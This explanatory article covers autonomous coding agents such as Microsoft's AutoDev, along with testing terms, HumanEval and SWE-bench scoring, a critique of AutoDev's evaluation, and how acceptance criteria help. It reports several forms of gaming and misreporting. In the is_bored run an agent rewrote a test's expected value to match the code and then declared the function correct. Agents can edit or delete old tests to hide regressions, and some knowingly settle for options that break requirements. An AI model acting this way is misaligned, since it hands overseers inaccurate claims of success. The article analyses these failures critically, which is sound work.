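# Autonomous software development agents such as AutoDev: how they write and test code, and how to check their work

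## What an autonomous development agent is and the testing terms needed

An autonomous development agent is a language model that works in a loop on a software project. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, changing a line, building the program or running its tests. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model declares the task done. The trajectory is the time-ordered record of all messages, actions and results in one run. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known commercial agents.

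AutoDev is an earlier research system that Tufano, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft presented in the paper *AutoDev* (March 2024). They built it to let a user state an objective, such as "write tests for this method", and leave the editing, building and testing to one or more agents.

An unrelated open-source coding plug-in is also called AutoDev, which causes some confusion. unit-mesh's *AutoDev for Intellij* adds a coding assistant to the IntelliJ editor, and a sister project does the same for Visual Studio Code. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the plug-in's repository was created in April 2023, almost a year before Microsoft's paper. Descriptions of the plug-in and Microsoft's AutoDev sound alike because the plug-in can also create a unit test, run it and try to repair it. A web page that mentions IntelliJ or the plug-in's "DevIns" language is about the plug-in.

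### One bug, fixed two ways

Take an online shop that promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer complains that she paid 5 euros for delivery on an order of exactly 50. Somewhere in the shop's code is this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`. With code completion, the older kind of AI assistance, a developer reads the complaint, searches the project for the place that sets the fee, opens the file and starts typing. The tool proposes the rest of the line. She accepts it, runs the tests and reads the output. A chat assistant inside the editor can write larger pieces, but Tufano and colleagues describe how developers still run the tests themselves, give the failure logs to the chat, sometimes look for context the model lacks, and repeat all this after each revision.

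With an agent, she hands over the complaint. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, break the loop that follows into four steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, which at the start is only the task description.
2. It searches the model's reply for tool calls (structured requests such as "run this test file") and for a statement that the task is complete.
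3. It carries out the tool calls, and for sensitive ones it may ask the developer's permission first.
4. If the task is still open, it adds the reply and the results to the conversation and starts again.

In the trajectory for the delivery bug, the agent might search for "shipping", look at the function, run the existing tests, make the one-character edit, add a test for an order of 50, run the tests again, and write a closing message. Some agents then commit the change (record it in the project's history) or propose it for merging.

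Because the developer no longer carries out the intermediate steps herself, she misses whatever she would have noticed while doing them. She receives a finished change and a claim that it works. The loop normally ends when the model declares success, often based on a test run in which the agent wrote some of the tests. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tests check.

### The testing terms

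Suppose the shop already had two tests:

```python
def test_large_order_ships_free():
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0

def test_small_order_pays():
    assert shipping_fee(20) == 5
```

Each of them is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs one small part of the program, here a single function, on a chosen input. The line that begins with `assert` is the assertion, which makes the test fail if its condition is false. A project's automated tests make up its test suite.

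Both tests pass on the faulty function. Together they run every line of it, including the one with the bug, so its coverage, the share of its code that the tests run, is 100 percent. Coverage is useful for finding code that no test runs, but high coverage is weak evidence that the code is right, because tests can run a faulty line without checking a case where it fails.

This test would have caught the bug:

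```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
```

The expected value, 0, comes from the shop's published terms. Those terms are the test oracle here, meaning the source used to determine the correct result. An oracle can be a specification, an older program, or a person who knows the business.

Suppose that an agent, or a developer in a hurry, runs the faulty function on 50, gets 5, and writes `assert shipping_fee(50) == 5`. The test passes, but it will fail when someone corrects the function. This is called the oracle problem, because a test needs a source of truth other than the code it checks.

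A regression is a change that breaks something that worked before. For example, a crude fix for the delivery bug would make the function return 0 for every order. The new test would pass, but every customer would get free delivery. An older test, `test_small_order_pays`, would fail and expose the mistake. An agent that is allowed to edit or delete old tests can remove both the failure message and the protection against regressions.

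A pull request is a change to a project that its author submits for review before anyone merges it. In collaborative projects, an agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, as Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing with Coding Agents*, and developers then review, revise and integrate it. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds the project and runs its test suite on each proposed change. Reviewers see a pass or fail beside the pull request. A pass means that the tests in the suite passed, including any that the agent has just added or altered.

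### Two benchmarks that apply these terms

Most published figures on coding agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are scored automatically. Two benchmarks appear often in the research on agents and tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. In each, the model receives the first line of a function and a description in words, and must write the body. One problem asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so `[5, 8, 7, 1]` gives 12. An answer is correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote all the problems by hand because they had trained their model on a large part of GitHub, the largest public host of code, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

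The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves at the first attempt. It is the simplest case of pass@k, under which a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem (they used 200), counting the number c that pass, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

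C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1, the formula simplifies to c/n, so if 50 of 200 attempts pass, pass@1 for that problem is 25 percent.

Good tests can make a mediocre code generator fairly strong by identifying which of its many attempts are correct. Codex-S, one of the models in Chen and colleagues, solved 37.7 percent of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the benchmark's unit tests were used to select the answer, but only 44.5 percent when the selected answer was the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. The benchmark's tests were written to check for a known correct solution, and a developer with a new bug report has no such tests.

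"One attempt" also means something different for an agent. Tufano and colleagues count a whole AutoDev conversation as one attempt, however many model calls and test runs it contains. A score counted this way reflects a quite different amount of work from the pass@1 of a bare model, which answers once.

HumanEval problems are short and have no surrounding project, so they cannot test whether a system can find the right place in a large body of code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test this. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue (a bug report or a feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept only candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call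 a function that only the human fix introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task the model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. Its change has to satisfy two groups of tests:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, and so show whether the change resolves the issue;
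- pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and must still pass, and so catch regressions.

In the shop example, the test for an order of exactly 50 would be fail-to-pass, and the two older tests would be pass-to-pass. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The scorers add the fail-to-pass tests after the agent has finished, so these are held-out tests, which the agent cannot read or run while it works. Visible tests are those the agent can read and run, including many of the pass-to-pass tests, which are already in the project.

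The typical task is to find and change a few lines in a large project. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the projects average 438,000 lines of code outside the tests, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. The best model in their main experiment, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. Those models did not work in a loop, though. A text search chose some files, and the model wrote its change without running anything.

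Scores have since risen greatly, but confidence in the scoring has not risen as much. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted for clear descriptions and valid tests (*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using even that subset to measure frontier coding ability (OpenAI post, cited in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026). Other variants extend the approach to more programming languages and longer tasks (described in the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, 2026).

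### How common agents are, and how long a task they can finish

Agents often leave traces in a project, such as an instruction file like AGENTS.md, a co-author line in a commit, or a typical branch name. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 active GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They estimate that between 22.20 and 28.66 percent of the projects had adopted coding agents as of 21 February 2026.

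The lower figure is a count of 15,467 projects with agent files, or with references to them in the list of files that version control ignores, and another 12,951 with only agent commits. The upper figure relies on a guess about hidden use. Only 61 percent of the projects with agent files also had agent commits, so the researchers assumed that, among projects that used agents but had no such files, 61 percent had agent commits too. They call the result "a very rough approximation", and the lower figure is more reliable.

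Adoption has grown quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates it at 15 to 19 percent in mid-October 2025. When the team repeated the search in April 2026, adoption among the older projects had reached 26.46 to 32.89 percent, according to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). Among 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, it was 71.83 to 76.15 percent. Many of these new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, which probably raises the figure.

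All these figures count projects with any trace of an agent, even if it is a single commit. Heavy use is rarer. The February data include a group of projects that had agent files, visible agent commits and at least ten commits since adoption. In about 24 percent of those projects, more than one commit in five showed signs of an agent. The sample doesn't include private company code.

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete is the 50% time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. The trend in this measure seems more robust than its absolute values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the horizon's doubling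 time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Figures from real work are more useful to someone about to delegate a task, and OpenAI has published some about its own staff's research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, without human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

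So agents have a somewhat less than even chance of completing an afternoon's work, at a company with early access to its own best models. The company is also evaluating its own product, and success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run but 25 percent of jobs writing software for inference and serving systems, which is much closer to ordinary development. TechRadar adds that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

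## How AutoDev turns an objective into code and test runs

In AutoDev, as in other agents, the language model only writes text, and the scaffold carries out the commands it finds there. Here is one such command, with a shortened file name, from an example run that Tufano and colleagues print in their paper:

```
write tests.py 5-5
    "assert is_bored('I am bored. This is boring!') == 1"
```

It replaces line 5 of a test file with a new assertion.

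### The path of one command

Before the run, the user sets the rules in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The YAML files list the commands that agents may use, and the user can keep the defaults or switch single commands on and off. The settings for Git, the version control tool, are finer. For example, a user can let an agent commit changes locally but not push them to the shared copy of the project. Unlike AutoDev, many current agents can also ask for permission during a run when a sensitive command comes up. The same files define how many agents take part and what each may do, for example a "Developer" that edits code and a "Reviewer" that comments on it.

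The user then states the objective in ordinary language. One of the paper's examples is a request for test cases that are syntactically correct, pass and contain no bugs. A component called the conversation manager opens the trajectory, a record that will hold every message and result.

Next, the agent scheduler chooses which agent acts. With a single agent there is nothing to choose. For several agents, Tufano and colleagues describe three methods:

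- Round robin: each agent acts in turn and carries out a fixed number of operations.
- Token-based: an agent keeps working until it issues a token, here a signal that its part is done.
- Priority-based: agents start in a set order of priority.

The scheduler sends the conversation so far to the chosen agent, and the model replies with text such as the `write` command above. The parser extracts the command and its arguments and checks that they are complete. A `write` command without a file path fails this check. So does a reply that mixes explanation into the command, which was the most common error in the paper's experiments. If the format is wrong, an error message goes into the conversation, the project stays unchanged, and the model can try again. Otherwise, the parser compares the command with the user's permissions.

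A valid command goes to the tools library, which contains the code that carries it out. Besides `write`, the library has other editing commands, ordinary text search, and a search for code similar to a given snippet. Agents can build and run the program, check syntax, run one test or the whole suite, and use git. The commands hide the details of each project, so an agent can type `test` without knowing which testing framework the project uses. Agents can also use `talk` to send a message, `ask` to request feedback from the user, and `stop` to end the run.

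AutoDev runs the commands inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The isolation is meant to keep harmful commands away from the rest of the user's machine. For the `write` command, the container changes line 5 and returns a confirmation. A test run can return hundreds of lines, so the output organizer selects the status and the errors, sometimes summarises the rest, and adds a message to the conversation. The model works from this shortened version, so it cannot react to a warning that the summary drops. A user who reads only the conversation will also miss the warning.

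A run ends when an agent issues `stop`, the conversation reaches the user's limit on steps or length, or the conversation manager detects a problem in the process or the container. The user can also step in. Agents use `stop` both when they have reached the goal and when they cannot get any further, so the command alone doesn't show whether they succeeded. The paper describes no component that checks a claim of success before the run closes.

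The AutoDev paper doesn't describe a planner either. No part of the system writes a plan, stores it or compares the work with it, although Tufano and colleagues advertise "autonomous planning". Instead, the model chooses each command based on the conversation so far. Some systems of the same period separated planning from coding. In *MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024), a planning agent wrote several step-by-step plans and rated its confidence in each. A coding agent then followed the highest-rated plan, and moved to the next one if repeated debugging failed. An AutoDev user has no written plan to read or correct before the first edit, and has to infer the agent's plan from its commands and any explanations it adds.

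### A worked run: the function `is_bored`

The `write` command comes from a run in which the agent had to test an existing function. `is_bored` counts "boredoms" in a text, and its description defines a boredom as a sentence that starts with the word "I". With variables renamed and comments added, the code is:

```python
import re

def is_bored(text):
    # cut the text into sentences at ".", "?" or "!"
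    parts = re.split(r'[.?!]\s*', text)
    # count the sentences that begin with "I" and a space
    return sum(part[0:2] == 'I ' for part in parts)
```

The user asked for a test with four or five assertions in a new file, and told the agent to run the test and confirm that it passes. The run then went as follows:

1. The agent wrote the test file.
2. It issued `test`, and the test failed. One assertion expected 2 for the text "I am bored. This is boring!", but the function returned 1.
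3. The agent explained that the function counts only sentences that start with "I" and a space, which "This is boring!" does not. It concluded that the test was wrong.
4. It issued the `write` command to change the 2 to a 1.
5. It ran `test` again. The report showed one test passed out of one, because all the assertions sat inside a single test function.
6. It announced that the tests were now correct and that the function behaved as expected.

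The correction was right. By the function's description, the answer is 1, because only the first of the text's two sentences starts with "I". A person could work this out without seeing the code.

However, the agent justified the change by what the code does. That worked because the code and the description agree on this text, but they don't agree on every text. For "Who did it? I.", the correct answer under the description is 1, since the second sentence consists of the word "I", but the code returns 0 because no space follows the "I". An agent that expected 1 and then "corrected" its test to match the code would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The same would happen if the code contained a planted fault.

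Tufano and colleagues present the run as evidence that AutoDev can evaluate its own output and fix bugs in it. This is fair for the test, which the agent wrote and which did contain a mistake, but the run is weaker evidence about the function. The objective required a passing test and didn't say what to do if the function itself was wrong, so changing the expected value was the shortest way to finish. The closing claim about the function's behaviour rests on a handful of inputs, and the agent changed the expected value for at least one of them to match the code.

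### The evaluation

Tufano and colleagues tested AutoDev on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They used one agent, based on the GPT-4 model gpt-4-1106-preview, and enabled editing, retrieval and testing. They switched off `ask`, so the agent received no human feedback after the objective.

The researchers tested AutoDev on two tasks, code generation and test generation. For code generation, they used the benchmark in its usual form and scored the agent's code with the human-written tests. For test generation, they kept the human-written solution, discarded the tests and asked the agent to write new ones. A generated test counted as a success if it passed on the solution and called the function.

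| Measure | Single answer from GPT-4 | AutoDev |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation, pass@1 (percent) | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| Test generation, pass@1 (percent) | 75 | 87.8 |
| Coverage of the tests that passed (percent) | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Overall coverage, with failed tests counted as zero (percent) | 74 | 88.8 |
| Length of a code generation run (tokens) | about 200 | 1,656 |
| Length of a test generation run (tokens) | 373 | 1,863 |

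AutoDev wrote correct code for 150 of the 164 problems, and the baseline in the paper corresponds to 110. For tests, the figures are 144 for AutoDev and 123 for the baseline.

The runs were short. An average code generation run had 5.5 commands, including 1.8 writes, 1.7 test runs and 0.25 incorrect commands. Test generation took 6.5 commands, with more searching and more errors. So the typical agent wrote something, tested it, often revised it once, and stopped. (The paper is inconsistent about `talk`. It lists `stop` as the only communication command available, yet counts some `talk` messages among the commands used.)

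The average code generation run contained 0.92 `stop` commands. Since `stop` ends a run, about one run in twelve must have ended without it. Tufano and colleagues do not report how often a run that ended with `stop` had produced wrong code. A person supervising an agent would want to know this, because it is the rate of false completion signals.

"AutoDev: Automated AI-Driven Development" does not state which tests the agent ran while it was writing code. The agent's input was a partial file with the description, which suggests that the human-written tests stayed hidden and that the agent wrote its own or used the examples in the description. If it wrote its own, mistakes in them could have misled it. Islam and colleagues attribute 8 percent of the HumanEval failures of Reflexion, another agent system, to incorrect tests that the model generated.

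An AutoDev run was about eight times as long as a single answer for code and five times as long for tests, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The difference in computation is larger, because the scheduler sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a code generation conversation grows evenly over 5.5 steps, the model reads around 4,000 tokens in total. Tufano and colleagues argue that a developer who receives a single answer would have to test it anyway, so part of the extra computation replaces human work. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent's tests are as useful as the ones the developer would have run.

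### How much the loop improved the code

The main result is the rise from 67.0 to 91.5 percent. Tufano and colleagues call this a 30 percent relative improvement, but it is 37 percent (24.5 divided by 67.0). The baseline is a larger problem, because they took the 67.0 from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which describes an earlier version of the model than the one AutoDev ran on. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the agent loop and a better model.

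A closer baseline is gpt-4-1106-preview with a single answer and no agent loop, which solves 83.7 percent of HumanEval according to OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of model scores. AutoDev's score is about 8 percentage points higher, a gain of 13 problems rather than the 40 implied by the paper's own comparison.

Even the 8 points are uncertain, because OpenAI and the AutoDev team used different prompts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on the same problems with 27 variations of the prompt, and scored the answers with HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with many more tests per problem. GPT-4o's score ranged from 75.0 to 87.8 percent, and the smallest range for any of the five models was 6.1 points. None of them was the model that AutoDev used, but different prompts alone can produce a gap of 8 points.

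Some of the gain may also have come from having more than one try. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with very simple alternatives in *AI Agents That Matter*. Their "retry" method asks the model for a solution, runs the example tests from the problem description, and asks again from scratch if any test fails, up to five times. The model sees no error message and does no debugging. Their "warming" method does the same but raises the temperature on later attempts, which makes the model's output more random.

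They ran each of these methods five times on a newer GPT-4 version, and did the same with two agent systems that the AutoDev paper also cites, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). Reflexion has the model write comments on its failed attempts before it tries again. LATS explores several solutions as branches of a tree.

| Method | GPT-4 version | HumanEval, pass@1 (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
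| Single answer | version in OpenAI's GPT-4 report | 67.0 | cited by Tufano and colleagues |
| Single answer | gpt-4-1106-preview | 83.7 | OpenAI |
| AutoDev | gpt-4-1106-preview | 91.5 | Tufano and colleagues |
| Single answer | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 89.6 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Retry | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 92.0 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Warming | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 93.2 | Kapoor and colleagues |
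| Reflexion | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 87.8 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| LATS | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 88.0 | Kapoor and colleagues |

Retrying matched or beat both agent systems and was far cheaper. One pass through the benchmark cost $2.45 with warming and $134.50 with LATS. The pattern held for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where a single answer scored 86.5, retry 88.8 and warming 90.6.

Kapoor and colleagues did not test AutoDev, so their results don't show that its loop was useless. In their tests, retry and warming added 2 to 4 points to the score of a single answer, less than the 8 points by which AutoDev beat OpenAI's figure, though the prompts differ here too. On this evidence the loop probably helped with code, by closer to 8 points than 24. Tufano and colleagues did not run a retry baseline on their own model, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from reading error messages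 and how much from trying again.

The AutoDev paper also claims second place on a public leaderboard of HumanEval scores, behind LATS at 94.4 and ahead of Reflexion at 91.0. Its lead over Reflexion is half a point, less than the 0.6 points that one problem is worth. The entries were also not comparable. Kapoor and colleagues found that the Reflexion and LATS teams had removed the problems without example tests, and that the LATS evaluation had marked some wrong answers as correct. When Kapoor and colleagues ran LATS five times on a newer model, the best score was 91.5.

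The claim that AutoDev was the best system "requiring no extra training data" is also poorly supported. The AutoDev paper's table marks Reflexion as needing extra training, but its text says Reflexion works without changing the model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues ran both Reflexion and LATS on standard GPT-4 models. Other agent systems had similar or higher scores. The system in *L2MAC* (2023) reached 90.2 percent with the same model version as AutoDev, and the one in *AgentCoder* (2023), which gives test writing to a separate agent, reached 96.3 percent with GPT-4.

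AutoDev's score comes without repeated runs or an error range. If we treat the 164 problems as a random sample, 150 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 86 to 95 percent. Most of the systems above score within that range, so their ranking is weak evidence of which is better.

HumanEval cannot show today whether an agent loop improves results. In OpenAI's table, o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, solves 99.3 percent of the problems without any tools, so an agent loop could raise the score very little.

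### What the test generation score measures

The baseline for test generation is much better because Tufano and colleagues prompted the same GPT-4 version for a single answer. The baseline's 75 percent and AutoDev's 87.8 percent are therefore directly comparable, and the relative improvement of 17 percent is correct. The loop clearly helped the model produce tests that pass.

The tests may not have been any better at finding faults. The agent could run each test against the same solution used to score it, see where the output differed from the expected value, and change that value, as it did with `is_bored`. The baseline had to predict the function's output without running it. A correction may have fixed a real mistake in the test or only copied whatever the function returned, and both count as a success.

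A test could also qualify while checking almost nothing. For example:

```python
def test_is_bored():
    assert is_bored("Hello world") >= 0
```

This test passes, calls the function and runs every line of it. It would also pass if the function always returned 0 or always returned 100. The objective for `is_bored` specified four or five assertions, but the scoring rule does not depend on what they check. The researchers did not run the tests on faulty versions of the functions, which they would have had to do to measure whether the tests can find faults.

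The coverage figures add little to the pass rates. Among tests that passed, coverage was 99.3 percent both with and without the loop. HumanEval functions are so short that a few calls usually run every line. The overall coverage figures, 88.8 percent with the loop and 74 percent without it, count every failed test as zero. Multiplying 99.3 percent by the two pass rates gives about 87 and 74.5 percent, close to what the paper reports. So the gain in overall coverage comes mostly from more tests passing.

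The human-written solutions are not fully reliable as a standard either. The *EvalPlus Poster* (2023), from the project behind HumanEval+, lists 18 defects in them, affecting 11 percent of the problems. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it is missing a pair of brackets. Under AutoDev's scoring rule, a test that correctly expects 31 December to be valid would count against the agent because it fails on that solution, while a test that expects the date to be invalid would count as a success.

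Of the 164 test generation runs, 20 failed even though the agent could see the results and try again. Tufano and colleagues do not break these failures down by cause. Some runs may have failed because of badly formed commands or because they hit a limit, and others because the agent never managed to repair its tests.

### What remained preliminary

The HumanEval test used only a small part of the system. Its problems have no surrounding project, so the agent had little to search for and nothing complicated to build. Git actions were not enabled, and there was only one agent, so the scheduler did not have to select between agents. Tufano and colleagues also did not test whether the permissions and the container would stop an agent that tried to do something harmful. They acknowledge that the HumanEval problems are simple, and planned to move on to larger, real codebases.

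The AutoDev paper describes an informal experiment in which a developer agent and a reviewer agent worked together on a complex bug. The reviewer could point out the developer's mistakes and suggest changes before any test had run. This is a plausible benefit, but the paper gives no success rate and no comparison with a single agent working for the same number of steps.

In a pilot study, developers started AutoDev from the command line and followed the conversation in the Visual Studio Code editor. One of them wanted to give feedback when the agents seemed unsure what to do next, so the team added the `ask` command. Developers reportedly found `talk` and `ask` helpful for understanding what an agent intended. The paper does not give the number of developers, their tasks or how often the agents succeeded. The measured results come from runs with `ask` switched off, so they do not show whether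 human feedback during a run improves the work.

The team planned to let users interrupt and redirect an agent, to build AutoDev into code editors as a chatbot, and to connect it to continuous integration and pull request review. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Paper Intros Fully Autonomous AI Framework, Turning Devs into Supervisors*, published around the same time as the paper, repeats the integration plans but doesn't mention a release. The paper doesn't link to any code. Neither source shows whether Microsoft later released AutoDev or used parts of it in a product.

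## Stating the task and planning the work

In the `is_bored` run, the user's objective didn't say what the agent should do if the function was wrong. The person who delegates a task has to settle such questions beforehand by stating what the program should do when the work is finished, what must not change, and how to check both. Developers call these checks acceptance criteria, and each is a statement about the finished program that a test can show to be true or false.

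### From "add refunds" to acceptance criteria

If the owner of the online shop asks an agent to "add refunds", the agent could arguably meet that request with a button that marks an order as refunded but sends no money. The criteria below rule out that button and several less obvious mistakes.

| Acceptance criterion | A wrong program that it excludes |
|---|---|
| A refund of 30 euros on a paid order of 120 sends 30 euros to the card the customer used, and the order shows it. | It marks the order as refunded and sends nothing. |
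| The refunds on one order never add up to more than the customer paid. | It compares each refund with 120 separately, and so pays out 100 euros twice. |
| If the same request arrives twice, the shop pays once. | It pays again when a timeout makes the browser resend the request. |
| If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above 200 euros, no money moves until a manager approves it. | It sends the money at once and emails the manager afterwards. |
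| Nobody can approve a refund that they requested. | It lets a manager approve her own request. |
| A refund does not change the delivery fee, and all existing tests pass unedited. | It subtracts a refund of 20 euros from an order of 60, recalculates delivery on the remaining 40, and charges 5 euros. |

The approval limit needs exact values, as the free delivery rule did. Three cases are enough to exclude three likely mistakes. A program with any one of these mistakes would fail one case and pass the other two.

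| Already refunded | New request | Manager needed? | Wrong program that fails this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.00 | No | It asks for approval at 200 euros or more. |
| 0 | 200.01 | Yes | It rounds amounts to whole euros before comparing them. |
| 150.00 | 100.00 | Yes | It checks each refund separately, so an employee can split a large one. |

The agent can turn these cases into tests, but the expected results come from the shop's policy, which is the test oracle. The agent couldn't learn the 200-euro limit by reading the code. The list is still missing some cases, such as two employees refunding the same order at the same moment. The owner can add that case or tell the agent to ask when the criteria don't cover a situation.

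### A build that works and tests that repeat

Before the agent starts, someone should build the unchanged project and run its tests. If some tests already fail, the agent may treat those failures as ones it caused, or spend the run fixing problems unrelated to its task.

Agents run tests repeatedly, so the tests should be fast. Ten runs of a 20-minute suite take more than three hours, so it helps to name a small group of tests for frequent use and keep the full suite for the end. The tests should also be consistent. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code hasn't changed. If a test fails at random in one run out of ten, an agent that runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one false failure, and it may then "repair" correct code. Tests are often flaky because they depend on the real clock, random numbers or outside services. The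 refund tests should use a stand-in for the payment service, which also prevents the agent from sending real money.

A working build can be hard to get. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, built a benchmark from real changes to Python and Java projects. They had more than 1,000 relevant tasks, but could produce a running environment for only about 400, and only about 200 of those had stable tests that targeted the intended behaviour. An agent new to a project is in much the same position as these researchers, though the project's own developers would do better.

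OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends starting with the right context for the task and keeping lasting guidance in the instruction file AGENTS.md. The build and test commands belong in that file, and the refund criteria belong in the task description.

### How much complete requirements help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software projects based on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Two models tried every project under three conditions: with only an incomplete request, with the same request after questioning a client, and with complete requirements from the start. A separate instance of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two models tested, played the client. A project counted as a success only if it passed all its acceptance tests.

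| Model | No answers (percent) | After questions (percent) | Complete requirements (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The differences are very large, though the "no answers" scores probably understate what the agents could do. The tests call each program in a fixed way, which the agent often had to learn from the client, so a program with the right behaviour but a different command would fail. The client was unusually helpful, because a supervising model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Even so, the agents scored 26 to 32 points lower when they questioned the client than when they had complete requirements, so a written specification is worth the effort even when the agent can ask questions.

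Sometimes the user doesn't know the requirements either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The paper's benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. Eight leading models solved 61 to 83 percent of the tasks when the instruction contained all five requirements. When it covered at most two and the models had to discover the rest from the project, their first submissions succeeded on 3 to 28 percent.

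The researchers created these gaps on purpose, so the effect on ordinary requests should be smaller. In 100 real sessions between users and agents, they found that 56 percent of first instructions lacked a requirement that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project about half of the useful later additions. Only the user could have supplied the others, as with the 200-euro limit.

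In TiGanEval, the simulated user reported consequences, such as an order charged twice, and agents often fixed the reported case without implementing the rule behind it. They failed to meet 40 percent of the reported requirements within the next two submissions, although the same models met 84 percent of that group when given the full specification. Adding the rule ("charge each order exactly once") to the criteria is therefore better than describing only the symptom.

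Missing requirements also cause many failures on existing projects. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six models, on 163 tasks, and the agents solved 31.5 percent on average. A model then traced each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, matching human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. Depending on the agent and model, misunderstood requirements accounted for 24.5 to 46.0 percent of all runs, planning for 5.5 to 17.8 percent and coding for 7.4 to 37.4 percent. Counting only the earliest mistake in each run somewhat inflates the share for requirements. One issue described how importing tab-separated files removed spaces, but omitted the requirement that comma-separated files keep their old behaviour.

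An agent can also break a requirement it has identified. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets the requirement, then settle for one that doesn't, for a reason they treat as acceptable. Having the agent report such choices and check each against the task raised pass@1 by an average of 5.09 percent on one benchmark and 7.06 percent on the hard part of another. A person can also ask the agent to list these choices at the end of any run.

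### REAgent: requirements written by an agent

Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, automated the step from a vague issue to explicit requirements. Their system works in rounds:

1. An agent explores the project, starting from the issue, and writes a requirements document with nine headings. These include the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour, the likely cause and the behaviour that must not change.
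2. Another agent writes a fix based on the document, plus ten test scripts. The scripts check both the reported problem and existing behaviour.
3. The system scores the document by the share of scripts that the fix passes. If all ten pass, it accepts the fix.
4. Otherwise, a third agent looks for conflicts with the issue, omissions and ambiguities, and its comments go into the next version of the document. After the last round, the system submits a fix based on the highest-scoring document.

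One issue in Django, a Python web framework, involved compressed files ending in `.Z` but didn't give the correct name of their encoding. An agent called Trae-agent guessed "Z" and produced a wrong fix. REAgent's document included the correct type, `application/x-compress`, and the resulting fix worked.

Kuang and colleagues tested REAgent with two models on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks, allowing up to four rounds. REAgent solved 29.2 percent of the issues on average, compared with 20.0 percent for Trae-agent, the best of five alternatives. The weakest, which retrieved code with a simple text search and wrote a fix from it, solved 4.3 percent. The paper's headline gain of 17.40 percent is REAgent's average lead over the alternatives in percentage points.

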